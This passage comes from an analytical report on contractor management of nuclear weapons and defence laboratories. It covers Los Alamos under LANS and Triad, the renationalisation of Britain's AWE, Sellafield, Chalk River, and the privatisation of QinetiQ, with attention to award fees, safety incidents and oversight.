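LANS restarted the least risky tasks first, with lower limits on the amount of material. Federal teams were still checking the riskier ones in November 2015. Production of warhead cores, known as pits, and testing of old ones stopped for roughly four years, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing*. It cites an internal estimate that the idle building cost more than a million dollars a day in lost productivity. The laboratory did not recover one method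 of recycling plutonium until 2025.

Some of the deficient evaluations were probably the university's work, since the problems came to light in the year of the handover. The laboratory lost the specialists under LANS. Nothing in the Energy Department's review suggests that LANS let them go to protect its fee, but the fee did not lead it to replace them either. LANS earned about four-fifths of its at-risk fee in 2008 and 2010, while hundreds of evaluations were deficient. A shortage of analysts does no visible damage for years, so it is hard to account for in a yearly rating.

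### The waste drum and the lost extensions

In February 2014 a drum of plutonium-contaminated waste from Los Alamos burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository more than 2,000 feet down in the salt beds of New Mexico. The laboratory had improperly treated waste containing nitrate salts, in breach of its state permit, and the contents reacted inside the drum. The accident contaminated 21 workers and shut the repository for about three years. Nuclear Watch New Mexico put the cost of reopening it at half a billion dollars or more.

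The drum was part of a cleanup with a deadline. After a wildfire came within miles of waste stored in tents, federal officials had promised New Mexico that they would remove the waste faster. The laboratory had committed to shipping 3,706 cubic metres, and it missed the target only because the accident closed the repository, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Weapons Complex Vol. 26 No. 3*. The volume shipped was easy to measure, but few people could tell whether the chemistry inside a drum was safe. This fits the theory that workers neglect what an employer cannot easily measure, although no investigator quoted here blamed the accident on haste.

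McMillan's message to staff that December shows how poorly the usual safety figures had reflected the danger. He reported that injuries and days lost to them were "lower than ever before", and that the laboratory had won a federal award for workplace safety. He also reported a mark of "unsatisfactory" and a score of zero for operations and infrastructure.

The Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015) reports that LANS received $6.25 million of a possible $63.4 million for 2014. Physics Today later reported that LANS received $18.2 million of a possible $40 million in award fee, plus $23.4 million in fixed fee. The possible total is the same in both accounts. Most likely, Physics Today gave the amounts before the NNSA applied a separate penalty for accidents that cause more than $2.5 million in damage. The penalty also reduced the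 fixed fee, so LANS could lose even that part after a serious accident.

The NNSA also refused LANS an extension for 2014 and took back one it had already granted. In January 2016 the NNSA and LANS agreed to pay $74 million to settle New Mexico's claims over the accident. The $57 million loss in fee was heavy for a contractor but only about a ninth of the estimated cost of reopening the repository. Congress also cut $40 million from the laboratory's cleanup programmes.

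In May 2015 an accident at an electrical substation at Los Alamos injured nine workers, one of them critically. By then LANS needed at least 51 points out of 100 in each of six areas to earn a contract extension. It scored 49 for operations and infrastructure, with weak results for safety, management systems and cybersecurity. This was its third year in a row without earning an extension. Those three years, together with the earlier extension that the NNSA had taken back, triggered a contract clause that ruled out any more. LANS left in 2018, about eight years before the latest date to which its contract could have been extended.

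The fee system punished bad performance and eventually led to the operator's removal, but the large penalties came after the damage. The substation accident happened less than five months after LANS learned that its 2014 fee had been cut by 90%, which was about as strong a warning as a fee can give. One accident is weak evidence of whether managers were trying harder, but it does show the limits of using a yearly payment to change everyday working habits.

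### Broken trust and too many rules

Staff had complained about the new contracts from the start, and Congress asked the National Research Council how management was affecting science at the weapons laboratories. The council's committee visited Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and at the first two it held public sessions without managers present. The committee judged that the relationship between the NNSA and the laboratories was broken. Officials had stopped trusting the laboratories to work safely and securely, so they checked individual decisions and prescribed procedures in detail.

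At a House Armed Services Committee hearing in February 2012, former Livermore director George Miller submitted figures showing that 113 federal directives imposed 7,752 separate requirements on the laboratories in 2007 (*Governance, Oversight, and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise*, 2012). Charles Shank, who co-chaired the Research Council's committee, told members of Congress that officials must monitor each transaction unless they trust a laboratory's systems enough to audit them instead.

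The committee thought checklists suited dangerous tasks but not research. Scientists told it that people ran fewer experiments because the purchasing steps, safety checks and certifications had become so burdensome. A Los Alamos scientist needed three or four signatures to take a laptop home. The evidence for fewer experiments comes from testimony and not from a count, but the committee heard similar accounts at all three laboratories.

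Many employees blamed the profit-making operators, but the committee found no evidence for this. When it asked where the burdensome rules came from, neither staff nor managers could say. The contracts contained little about how to manage science, and the laboratory directors convinced the committee that they still put the public interest first. Their assurances are weak evidence, since few directors would have said otherwise. The committee also rejected the claim that fees alone had made the laboratories more expensive. Pensions and taxes contributed too. LANS paid New Mexico between $74 million and $91 million a year, more than its fee, in a tax from which the university had been exempt.

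Terry Wallace, a senior Los Alamos manager, told Lucibella and Levine that the yearly contract rewarded compliance with federal regulations, and that the Energy Department had many regulations about matters such as conferences and bottled water but none about science. The committee's figures partly support him. Only 6 to 10% of the at-risk fee at Los Alamos and Livermore depended directly on the quality of science and engineering, and the committee warned that managers who were not trusted might concentrate on whatever earned the most.

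Tyler Przybylek, the former NNSA official who was the main author of the Los Alamos contract, gave a different explanation of how fees led to more rules. He told Physics Today that the agency began as a demanding customer but ended up "having to justify paying all that fee", and so it began to micromanage. If he was right, the fee led to extra rules because it made officials anxious, an effect that nobody would find by reading the contract. Sandia is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because its at-risk fee was much smaller and the committee found that distrust and rigid procedures had spread there as well.

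The committee was less convincing about safety. It recommended that Congress and the NNSA recognise that safety and security systems had improved "to the point where they no longer need special attention". Eugene Aloise of GAO disagreed at the same hearing. He accepted that micromanagement was wasteful, but thought the continuing problems came from "ineffective oversight" rather than too much of it. Sixteen months later McMillan stopped the plutonium work. Shank had said that plutonium needed special care, so the committee was not proposing to relax oversight everywhere, but Aloise was right about the plutonium building. Federal officials oversaw the laboratory in great detail but did not make sure it had enough criticality analysts.

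### The critic and the contract's author

Gusterson blamed the new structure for much of the decline. In his account, Bechtel increased the fee tenfold and rewarded senior managers, while rising costs led to heavy job losses at Livermore. He said the new managers lacked the rapport that earlier ones had built by rising through the ranks. He also claimed that managers discouraged scientists from raising concerns that might affect bonuses. This would be the most serious charge for safety, but the summary of his article gives no example. Two events are evidence against it: the director of Los Alamos himself stopped the plutonium work, and the laboratory disclosed its own permit violations after the drum burst.

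Przybylek defended the reasoning behind the contract more than its results. He had expected friction between the university's scientists, who were used to doing things their own way, and industrial managers, who would insist on proper procedure, "motivated by fee and probably some reputational concern". He had also assumed that a builder as large as Bechtel would bring strong systems for finance, purchasing and personnel. "For whatever reason", he said, the model never worked as intended, and he accepted that the contractor's structure must be partly at fault.

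Robert Kuckuck, the last director under the university's non-profit contract, thought that industry had not sent its best people and that none of those who came saw a career at the laboratory. Another former official said the staff soon realised they could wait for the industrial managers to rotate out. The fee gave the companies a reason to improve Los Alamos, but these accounts suggest that the people who had to make the improvements were there only temporarily. Gusterson and Przybylek could both accept that this was a problem.

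Greg Mello, who directs the Los Alamos Study Group, objected that the laboratory's director was also president of LANS. The director therefore had to seek more revenue for the company's board while also giving the government an honest yearly judgement on whether its nuclear weapons were safe and reliable.

### Livermore under the same contract

A profit fee does not seem to make a laboratory dangerous by itself. Los Alamos and Livermore both had one, but Jacobson (2015) describes their yearly reviews for 2014 as in "stark contrast" in *PERs Highlight Very Different Years for Los Alamos, Livermore in FY 2014*. The NNSA criticised the leadership at Los Alamos and praised Livermore's managers for turning things around. It gave Livermore 91% for its weapons work, according to NNSA's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC, DE-AC52-07NA27344, Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Fee*.

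Livermore had problems too, including the acid accident and the 40% mark for leadership in 2013. Aloise told Congress that safety and security problems had contributed to shutdowns at both laboratories. Livermore's transition was also harsher than Los Alamos's. Its workforce fell from about 9,000 to 7,000 through layoffs and voluntary departures, and researchers complained about workload, bureaucracy and morale. One might expect accidents under these conditions, but no large one followed.

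The comparison makes it hard to argue that the contract alone caused the failures at Los Alamos, but the contract may still have contributed. A fee that does little harm at Livermore might still do harm at Los Alamos, where a missing analyst or a badly packed drum matters more. A simpler explanation is that Los Alamos was harder to run under any contract, and two laboratories are too few to tell which is right. More money also depended on the performance ratings at Los Alamos, where the at-risk fee was $40 million in 2014, compared with roughly $28 million at Livermore.

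### Triad, the non-profit successor

On 1 November 2018, the non-profit company Triad took over Los Alamos. Its members are Battelle, Texas A&M University and, once again, the University of California. The contract covered five years with five one-year options, and the competition terms capped the fee at $30 million a year, excluding work outside the main weapons mission, according to *Triad Takes Over at Los Alamos* (Leone, 2018). The new director, Thomas Mason, was also Triad's president, so the double role that Mello criticised continued under a non-profit operator.

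The award fee continued too. For the year to September 2025 Triad earned 89% of it, according to NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025):

| Goal | At-risk fee | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | $9.96m | 90% |
| Global nuclear security | $2.85m | 93% |
| Science and technology | $2.85m | 98% |
| Safety, security and business operations | $4.27m | 85% |
| Construction and infrastructure | $4.27m | 75% |
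| Leadership | $4.27m | 93% |

These sums add up to about $28.5 million, of which Triad earned roughly $25 million. Triad, a non-profit, could thus earn slightly more for its marks than the profit-making operator at Livermore could in 2013, before adjusting for inflation. The 2018 change removed the shareholders who had received the profits, but it kept the yearly marks and the incentive to earn them.

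A single goal covers safety, security, finance, legal work, computing and several other functions. The NNSA's evaluators listed repeated breaches of the gloves in gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium, as well as contamination, electrical shocks and long-unrepaired fire-protection faults. They noted "a high number of both reportable and non-reportable incidents" across the site. They still rated Triad's performance on the goal "very good", and Triad lost 15% of the fee for that goal, about $640,000.

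The Energy Department had already cited Triad for at least four incidents in the plutonium building between February and July 2021, according to Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Lab Contractor Cited For Series of Plutonium Facility Safety Violations*. Between January 2023 and June 2026 the DNFSB's resident inspectors counted four preventable glovebox fires, the latest in a furnace that workers had left unattended. In three of the four cases staff had changed the work without a new evaluation of the fire risk, according to Nuclear News' *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion* (2026). Most gloveboxes have no automatic fire suppression, and managers had accepted these evaluations as a substitute in about 2017, when LANS was in charge.

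Other lapses in 2026 involved labels and communication. In January a plutonium worker had breathing symptoms after an unexpected reaction with a chemical whose container carried two labels, according to the Santa Fe New Mexican's *Labeling mix-up causes spill at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2026). In April a torn waste bag spread contamination along a corridor, according to the DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026). In May workers blocked a ventilation duct that forms part of the building's containment and did not tell the control staff, who discovered it the next day and declared a violation themselves (DNFSB, 2026). Inspections also missed a storage problem for about two months, partly because they had not counted a container of cleaning solution. The investigating team suggested making the criticality notices easier to read (DNFSB, 2026).

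Workers sometimes responded well. In February 2026 they unexpectedly found plutonium fragments from an earlier accident, in which a container had suddenly lost pressure while workers were cutting it. They stopped and reported the find, according to the DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending February 13, 2026* (2026). Such reports made Triad's record unusually detailed, at least until the DNFSB paused their publication in the summer of 2026, so a long list of small events may reflect close inspection as much as poor care.

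Careless work in the plutonium building continued under Triad, after the profit-making companies were removed. Triad's record is not enough to establish whether removing them made the building safer or more dangerous, because the university was part of both operators, the yearly ratings continued, and the amount of work grew. In 2025 Triad moved the building towards round-the-clock operation while making pits for the W87-1 warhead, which meant more hours in which something could go wrong.

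Old hazards have also persisted under every operator. On 4 December 2026 New Mexico ordered the Energy Department to remove 2,600 drums of radioactive waste from Los Alamos by the end of 2031, according to ABC News' *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab* (2026). State officials described the drums as deteriorating. The waste has been a worry since a wildfire in 2000, when the University of California ran the laboratory alone.

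Triad, which began its ninth year running Los Alamos in November 2026, has had no accident like the one involving the drum and no stoppage like that of 2013. That is to its credit, but LANS had run the laboratory for seven years before the plutonium work stopped, and a committee of experts had judged its safety systems sound a year earlier.

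## Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment: contracted out, then taken back

In 2018 Los Alamos replaced a for-profit operator with a non-profit one but was still run under contract. Britain went further with its own warhead laboratory, the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE). In July 2021 the Ministry of Defence ended a private contract to run AWE and took over the company that employed the staff and held the nuclear licences. AWE's two main sites are in Berkshire. Scientists at Aldermaston design warheads and technicians there make the parts, while workers at Burghfield, a few miles away, assemble and dismantle the weapons.

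AWE kept the same buildings and regulator and most of its staff when the government took it over, so comparing it before and after comes close to isolating the effect of ownership. The comparison is imperfect because spending on the warhead programme also rose steeply.

### From ministry to consortium

The state ran the warhead sites itself until 1993, when the ministry hired Hunting-BRAE to operate them as a GOCO. In 1999, after a competition, it awarded a 25-year contract to a consortium, AWE Management Ltd. The defence secretary, Wallace (2020), gave Parliament this history when he announced that the arrangement would end.

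Under the contract, as now, the ministry owned the sites, while AWE plc employed the workforce and held the nuclear site licences. AWE Management Ltd owned all the ordinary shares in AWE plc and held the contract with the ministry. The ministry also kept a special share in AWE plc, a kind of golden share, which protected its ownership of the sites and gave it some control over contracts, according to *AWE renationalisation "is not a magic bullet"* (2020), a statement from Nuclear Information Service, a group that monitors Britain's nuclear weapons.

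At first, the state owned a third of the consortium through British Nuclear Fuels, and Lockheed Martin and Serco owned a third each. The American engineering company Jacobs took over the state's third in 2008. In 2016, after concerns about the consortium's performance, Lockheed Martin raised its stake to 51%, leaving Serco and Jacobs with 24.5% each.

### Safety under the consortium

In August 2010 a fireball at Aldermaston burned an employee. A judge fined AWE £200,000, according to the BBC's *Weapons firm AWE fined £200,000 for fireball*.

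ONR gives each site a routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced level of regulatory attention. It inspects sites in enhanced attention more often and in more detail. The rating does not mean that a site is unsafe to operate, and ONR never concluded that this was true of AWE. ONR's *Nuclear site returns to routine regulatory attention after safety improvements* (2025) dates Aldermaston's enhanced status from 2013 and attributes it to ageing facilities and delays in replacing them. According to Nuclear Information Service, the enhanced attention was expected to last only two years. In March 2019 ONR concluded that AWE had not made enough progress for an inspection that could have ended the enhanced status.

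Private operation alone does not explain the rating. The National Audit Office's *Managing infrastructure projects on nuclear-regulated sites* (2020) lists ONR's ratings for each defence site from 2012–13 to 2018–19. Rolls-Royce, which makes submarine reactor cores at Raynesway in Derby, and BAE Systems, which builds the submarines at Barrow-in-Furness, own and run their sites for profit, and both had routine ratings in all seven years. The ministry paid all three companies, but only AWE's sites needed extra inspection. Rolls-Royce's and BAE's work may have been easier to keep safe, since neither company handles plutonium.

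ONR also used legal powers against AWE that the DNFSB lacks. In July 2015 it served an improvement notice, an order to fix a breach by a set date. AWE had failed to show that its long-term strategy for 1,000 drums of radioactive waste would reduce the risk to staff and the public, according to DW's *UK to retake direct control of nuclear warheads site* (2020).

An electrical accident injured an AWE employee during test work on 27 June 2017. The company pleaded guilty, and a court fined it £1 million, according to ONR's *AWE fined £1 million at sentencing hearing* (2018). Two years before the accident, inspectors had raised concerns about the safety of the people doing this work, according to the BBC's *AWE Aldermaston*. AWE said it had since reviewed electrical safety across its sites.

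On 20 June 2019 a contractor removing asbestos at Aldermaston used a chisel on a live 415-volt fuse box and narrowly escaped injury. The court heard that "mixed messages" from AWE had led to the incident (BBC's *AWE fined over contract worker's 415-volt 'near miss'*). AWE pleaded guilty again, and in December 2020 the court fined it £660,000 (ONR's *AWE pleads guilty to health and safety offence* (2020)). Neither accident involved a radiation risk. The second is more troubling because it came after the company-wide review.

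AWE also struggled to show that one of its uranium buildings was safe. Each facility on a British nuclear site needs a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that the facility is safe enough for a stated use. Operators must review safety cases periodically. ONR's *Implementation of the Uranium Technology Centre Facility Safety Justification* (2021) describes the review AWE submitted in 2016 as inadequate or incomplete, so inspectors could not decide whether the building could run safely for another ten years.

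AWE wrote a new safety case in March 2021, four months before the change of ownership, and ONR accepted it that September. Some work was still outstanding, including a repair to ventilation ducts on the roof. The inspectors agreed with AWE that bringing the old building up to modern standards was not reasonably practicable and that removing the uranium by 2026 would do more good.

### The late warhead factory

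In 2011 the ministry approved MENSA, a project to replace Burghfield's ageing assembly buildings, expecting to spend £734 million and open the new facility in 2017. By October 2019 the forecast cost had risen to £1,806 million and the opening date had slipped to 2023. Two other AWE projects, one for handling enriched uranium and one for warhead experiments, also ran late or over budget.

The delay affected safety because staff had to keep working on warheads in the old buildings. In 2016 ONR allowed AWE to use the buildings for three more years, and the ministry expected to spend £21 million on upgrades to keep that permission.

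Until 2016 AWE earned more under its contract when work was delayed. The ministry sometimes postponed tasks to save money within a financial year. The contract counted the postponed spending as a saving, and AWE received a share of it. The ministry also kept paying AWE's management fees while the project was delayed. According to the National Audit Office, these terms contributed to a £97 million increase in cost.

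AWE also passed its suppliers' overruns on to the ministry. In 2014 it reimbursed the costs of 91% of its supply-chain contracts, and the ministry in turn reimbursed AWE, so neither AWE nor most of its suppliers had much reason to keep costs down.

The ministry renegotiated the contract in 2016, bringing it under new regulations that let the ministry see more of its supplier's costs. It also agreed with AWE to settle the scope, schedule and cost of work every one to three years. AWE moved 85% of its suppliers to firm prices or target costs. According to a 2020 National Audit Office report, independent reviewers found in 2017 that the new terms were an improvement but "not well suited" to a large, long building project such as MENSA. Presumably the problem was that the two sides would renegotiate several times before the building was finished.

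### Blaming the contract, or the ministry

According to RUSI, many Whitehall officials and some of AWE's own staff had complained for years that the GOCO model was not working. AWE had supervised its subcontractors badly and produced designs that were too elaborate, including blast doors that were stronger or more complex than necessary. The ministry sent it formal notices of poor performance in 2014 and 2015. Officials later told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that poor contracting had made it hard to get contractors to improve.

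The evidence against the ministry is stronger, at least judging by the extra cost. It let construction start before the designs were complete because it wanted the building by a certain date. AWE and ONR had also split the project into four stages for approval, so designers worked on the electrical and mechanical systems separately from the building. The interior and exterior designs did not match, and re-planning took three years. The National Audit Office attributed £399 million of the extra cost to the early start, about 37% of the total and four times the increase it linked to the fee terms. In *Nuclear Power Stations*, Heappey (2020), a defence minister, attributed a further £339 million to several causes, including changes to project management, design approvals and construction.

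The ministry also did not identify poor progress on the projects until late 2013, two years after approving them, and did not understand the scale of the problem until 2015. It had placed MENSA inside a £20 billion warhead programme, without the separate controls that a £734 million project could have had. It later acknowledged that neither its own staff nor the site operators knew enough to challenge regulators, which led to over-specified designs.

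RUSI adds that ministers kept putting off the decision on a new warhead. A 2006 policy paper had led people to expect the decision between 2010 and 2015, but it came in 2020. Until then, AWE had to design a factory without knowing what weapon the factory would assemble.

Other projects suggest that the ministry would have had trouble with any operator. It also started building too early at Barrow, where costs rose by 116%, and at Raynesway, where the new reactor factory turned out to be too small. In the 1980s, when the state still ran Aldermaston, the ministry awarded building contracts there before anyone had designed the equipment that would go inside. The National Audit Office found it "disappointing" that officials had repeated mistakes from more than thirty years earlier.

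American officials have had similar trouble with contractors. At a uranium plant for the weapons programme, poor coordination between designers left too little room for the equipment, and it cost $540 million to raise the roof.

The contract still made things worse. The company earned more when work was postponed, so it had little reason to object, and ministers with a tight budget were happy to postpone. In Hart and colleagues' model, a private operator cuts costs at the public's expense, but at Burghfield the operator and the ministry could both gain, for a year at a time, from leaving people in old buildings.

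### What changed in July 2021

The ministry said it wanted to simplify its relationship with AWE and make it easier to invest in staff, technology and buildings (Trendall, 2020, *Government brings nuclear warheads in house to enable investment in technology*). It did not say how much ending the contract about four years early would cost.

Renationalisation transferred only the consortium's shares to the ministry, which already owned the sites. AWE plc kept its staff and licences. It still works under a management contract that reimburses its costs and adds a fee, but the fee is now tiny and stays within a company that the state owns. AWE's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) gives a fee of £2.2 million on revenue of £2,148.6 million for the year to March 2025. Triad earned roughly ten times as much from its performance ratings at Los Alamos in a similar period.

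Under the contract, the consortium's shareholders oversaw AWE's managers. The ministry now shares the role of shareholder with UK Government Investments (UKGI), the government's specialist in managing state-owned companies. UKGI also helped recruit a new chair and board (UKGI's *Atomic Weapons Establishment*).

RUSI expected that public ownership, besides bringing AWE under the Freedom of Information Act, would make it harder to withhold financial details as commercially confidential. Ministers now answer to Parliament more directly for AWE and present its annual report there. The report gives results for 16 of the 18 performance measures that the board considers most important, and the other two are secret. Some of the published results are unflattering, such as the poor condition of the equipment.

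Under a new shareholder, AWE would still have old buildings and the ministry would still lack the nuclear expertise it had lost. David Cullen, the director of Nuclear Information Service, pointed out that AWE was already on its third chief executive since 2016 and doubted that another reorganisation would achieve much without a commitment to openness. He also blamed the ministry, as AWE's customer, for overseeing the problems for so long.

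### Ratings, accidents and costs since 2021

| | Under the consortium, 2000–2021 | Publicly owned, July 2021–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ONR's attention to Aldermaston | Enhanced from 2013 | Enhanced until March 2025, then routine |
| Fines for accidents or near misses | £200,000 (2010), £1 million (2017), £660,000 (2019) | None known |
| Improvement notices include | Radioactive waste strategy, 2015 | Explosives handling, since closed |
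| Yearly cost, not adjusted for inflation | About £0.8 billion on average over the planned contract | £1.8 billion and £2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025 |

The public years look better on ratings and fines. When ONR returned Aldermaston to routine attention, it praised the site's leadership, decision-making, internal checks, maintenance and programme for closing old facilities. The site had spent about eight years in enhanced attention under the consortium and nearly four under the ministry, and it kept its routine rating in the months that followed, according to ONR (2025).

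Public ownership may deserve some of the credit, but some improvements began before the takeover. Independent reviewers found in 2018 that supervision of AWE's projects was much better than in 2016, and AWE wrote the new safety case for the uranium building while the consortium still owned the company. Sites whose owners did not change also improved. In 2025–26 ONR moved Devonport, the dockyard where the private company Babcock maintains nuclear submarines, back to routine attention (ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026)). The year before, ONR had noted that performance was improving across the ministry's sites.

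Accidents continued, and ONR served AWE an improvement notice after an error in handling explosives at Aldermaston. It found that AWE had failed to plan, organise and control the procedure properly. AWE had until 20 August 2025 to comply (Newbury Today, *AWE told to improve by nuclear regulator*), and ONR was later satisfied that it had (Langford, *AWE resolves safety notice over explosive handling breach*).

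A worker also died on a construction project at AWE. ONR prosecuted the builder, Balfour Beatty, which pleaded not guilty in March 2026 (ONR, 2026). AWE does not seem to have been prosecuted for anything that happened after July 2021. Cases take a year or more to reach court, so the most recent incidents may not have led to prosecutions yet.

ONR's inspectors also grade individual visits, giving green where no formal action is needed and amber where they want improvements. In January 2026, ONR gave AWE a green for how it learns from incidents. In February it inspected the explosives unit and gave two ambers, one for radiation rules and one for control of operations (ONR, *Atomic Weapons Establishment Aldermaston*, 2026). In July it gave AWE another green, for how well it acts as an intelligent customer towards its own suppliers.

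AWE calls its safety performance "world class" because its injury rate was 0.224 on an American scale, below its limit of 0.3. Los Alamos had record-low injury figures in the year one of its waste drums burst, so AWE's rate should also be treated with caution.

Equipment figures may be more informative. AWE's ten most sensitive major pieces of equipment were available only 62% of the time in 2024–25, against a target of 85%. This was partly because of furnace repairs, coolant problems and a decision to stop operations in one facility to address a problem in how staff controlled their work. Pauses in old facilities also contributed to AWE delivering 63% of its priority orders, against a target of 85%. Managers who miss targets because they stopped work may be showing more care than managers who hit them. But the old plant is still a hazard, and AWE lists a serious accident in its ageing facilities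 among its main risks. It blames a "historic lack of investment", and the state was the investor both before and after 2021.

Spending has grown very quickly, with AWE's revenue rising by 18% in 2024–25 alone. Much of the money pays for new buildings and a replacement warhead, so the rise does not show that public ownership is less efficient. But it makes safety before and after the takeover harder to compare, because the consortium never had this much money for maintenance and new plant.

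In October 2026, AWE was about to apply for planning permission to rebuild much of Aldermaston, a scheme compared to the London 2012 Olympics for complexity (Hinman, 2026, *How much will the AWE Aldermaston build cost West Berkshire in consultants?*). It will be a better test of the ministry than MENSA was, because the ministry can no longer blame a consortium if construction starts before the designs are ready.

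### The National Nuclear Laboratory, Sellafield and Chalk River

Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory, which studies reactor fuel and radioactive waste, went through a similar cycle much faster. The government created it in 2008 from the research arm of British Nuclear Fuels, and in 2009 hired Serco, Battelle and the University of Manchester to manage it. The government let that contract end in 2013 and has since owned and run the laboratory through a company with its own board. The contract was too short to reveal much about safety. The laboratory's most important building is also on the Sellafield site in Cumbria, where a different company holds the nuclear licence, so changing the laboratory's managers did not change who was legally responsible for the site.

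Sellafield, Britain's largest store of nuclear waste, is a closer parallel to AWE. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, a public body, owns the site. In 2008 it transferred the shares in the operating company, Sellafield Ltd, to a private consortium, and in 2016 it took them back after years of delays and rising costs. The National Audit Office found that delays to most of the authority's big projects shrank after 2015–16. Sellafield Ltd attributed much of the improvement to a working group with its regulator, which would have been possible under either owner.

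Safety at Sellafield has improved less clearly. In April 2020 a worker suffered burns to 15–20% of the body while working on high-voltage equipment, and a court fined the company £320,000 (ONR's *Sellafield Ltd pleads guilty following electrical safety incident* (2020)). Ten years after the return to public control, the site was still in enhanced attention, and its most dangerous old ponds and silos were in significantly enhanced attention. In September 2026 both the main and backup air supplies to workers in protective suits failed, forcing an emergency evacuation (Shield (2026), in *Sellafield safety incidents revealed in new ONR report*). Sellafield inherited waste from the 1950s that no owner could have cleared in a decade, so its ratings reflect the hazard more than the ownership.

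The same authority also showed that a public body can be a poor buyer. In 2014 it awarded a 14-year contract to close down old power stations and research sites. The High Court ruled in 2016 that it had chosen the wrong winner. The authority paid £97.3 million to settle with a losing bidder and ended the contract nine years early, according to the National Audit Office's *Terminating the Magnox contract*.

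Canada moved in the opposite direction. Its main nuclear laboratory, at Chalk River in Ontario, belongs to a state corporation, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which used to run it. In late 2007 the nuclear regulator kept the laboratory's reactor shut because AECL had not connected two cooling pumps to an emergency power supply. Hospitals began to run short of the medical isotopes it made, so Parliament passed a law allowing the reactor to restart without the regulator's consent. In January 2008 the government dismissed the regulator's president, Linda Keen. Public ownership had made the government responsible for both reactor safety and isotope supply, and it put supply first. In 2015 a private consortium took over running the laboratory under a GOCO contract, while AECL kept the site and its liabilities. In 2025 AECL chose another consortium, which includes the American companies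 BWXT and Amentum, as the next operator.

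## Selling a defence research agency: QinetiQ and the Nimrod crash

The British state kept AWE's sites whoever ran them, but between 2001 and 2006 the Ministry of Defence turned most of its main defence research agency into a company called QinetiQ and sold most of the shares. The staff who moved included people who advised the ministry on whether its equipment was safe and worth buying. In September 2006 an air force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that QinetiQ, the ministry's independent adviser, had approved work on the aircraft's safety case without reading the reports.

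### What the agency did

The ministry formed the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA) in April 1995 by merging about a dozen science and technology offices with an existing research agency. DERA advised officials on what equipment to buy, researched new technology, and ran the firing ranges and test centres where the forces tried out equipment. The ministry provided the vast majority of its income. In return, according to the National Audit Office's *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007), officials could call on unique expertise when planning ahead or specifying what they needed.

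That expertise makes a ministry an intelligent customer. Officials buying a radar need help judging the manufacturer's claims from people who have worked on radars and who gain nothing if the sale goes through.

Between 1992 and 1998 the ministry cut its research budget by more than 40% in real terms, to less than £500 million a year, and DERA struggled to maintain its range of skills. In RUSI's *The Privatization of Qinetiq*, the editor Bill Kincaid called these cuts the main reason for the sale. He pointed out that the United States had also cut its defence budget in the early 1990s but had kept up its research spending. If Kincaid is right, privatisation was partly an effect of the budget cuts, which makes it harder to tell which of the two caused the later damage.

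### The managers who recommended a sale

In October 1997 DERA's managers, led by the chief executive John Chisholm, set out five options. The agency could carry on as it was, franchise its work to laboratories managed by universities, push into civil markets, become a company with outside shareholders, or give up all the work that the defence industry could do. The managers recommended either franchising to university-run laboratories or bringing in outside shareholders. They noted that only a sale would bring the government much more money, and estimated that selling the whole agency would raise £780 million.

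DERA's managers did not point out that private investors might also make them rich. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Conduct of the Privatisation*, the ministry accepted their recommendation without independent checks, despite this conflict of interest. The ministry told the National Audit Office that it saw no reason to validate a policy decision based on the managers' analysis. Chisholm said he later raised the risk of managers making large returns, when the ministry was looking for a private investor, but by then it had been committed to a sale for years.

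The ministry spent two years consulting on what to sell. It first favoured selling almost everything, but the US Department of Defense worried about private owners taking over sensitive work, including collaboration with foreign laboratories. The ministry therefore decided to keep about a quarter of the staff. Between 1998 and 2001 the House of Commons Defence Committee published four reports on the plan and concluded that its risks outweighed its benefits, but the ministry went ahead.

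DERA split in July 2001. About 9,000 people went to QinetiQ, and about 3,000 stayed in government as the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Dstl kept the most sensitive work and was meant to preserve the ministry's ability to act as an intelligent customer. The test ranges went to QinetiQ without competition, even though the ministry regarded them as critical.

The split also gave defence manufacturers a reason to be more guarded with their designs. They had often shared them with DERA without checking whether their contracts required it, because they thought of the agency as part of the ministry. Most of DERA was now about to become a possible competitor. Staff sorted about 148,000 records, mostly within eight months, to decide which ones QinetiQ could keep. The manufacturers received lists afterwards, but the descriptions were often too vague for them to check. The National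 Audit Office found that the ministry had done more than the law required and that nobody had sued.

### A minority stake, then the stock market

The ministry wanted a private investor to build up the business before a stock market flotation. The Treasury had credited the ministry's budget with £250 million from the sale, on condition that the deal closed by 31 March 2003. Any money above that sum would go to the Treasury, so the ministry had less reason to hold out for a better price.

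In February 2003 the Ministry of Defence sold 37.5% of QinetiQ. The Carlyle Group, an American private equity firm, bought 33.8%, and managers and employees bought the rest. On the same day QinetiQ signed the Long Term Partnering Agreement, a 25-year contract to run the test ranges. The ministry had chosen Carlyle as preferred bidder before settling the terms of that contract or deciding who would cover a deficit in the pension fund. Carlyle then negotiated £55 million off the valuation of QinetiQ.

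The ministry had not properly worked out what the testing contract was worth to QinetiQ. According to the National Audit Office, the ministry therefore could not tell whether a better deal as a customer made up for the money it lost on the sale. This was an early sign that the ministry would struggle to be an intelligent customer of its former agency.

QinetiQ grew quickly, largely by buying American defence companies. Its shares were worth £125 million in 2003. When the ministry floated the company in February 2006, they were worth £1.3 billion, including £150 million of new money. By October 2007 the ministry had received £576 million after costs and still held 19% of the company, worth another £235 million.

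QinetiQ's ten most senior managers had invested £537,250 between them. At the flotation their shares were worth £107 million, about 200 times as much. The National Audit Office judged that this was more than they had needed as an incentive. The ministry replied, correctly, that taxpayers had also made more than expected. It added that the managers' returns reflected the growth of the business.

The ministry also kept a special share, a form of golden share. The share let the ministry protect certain strategic assets and veto any contract or activity that would give someone unacceptable influence over QinetiQ, contrary to Britain's defence interests. It also let the ministry make QinetiQ follow rules on conflicts of interest.

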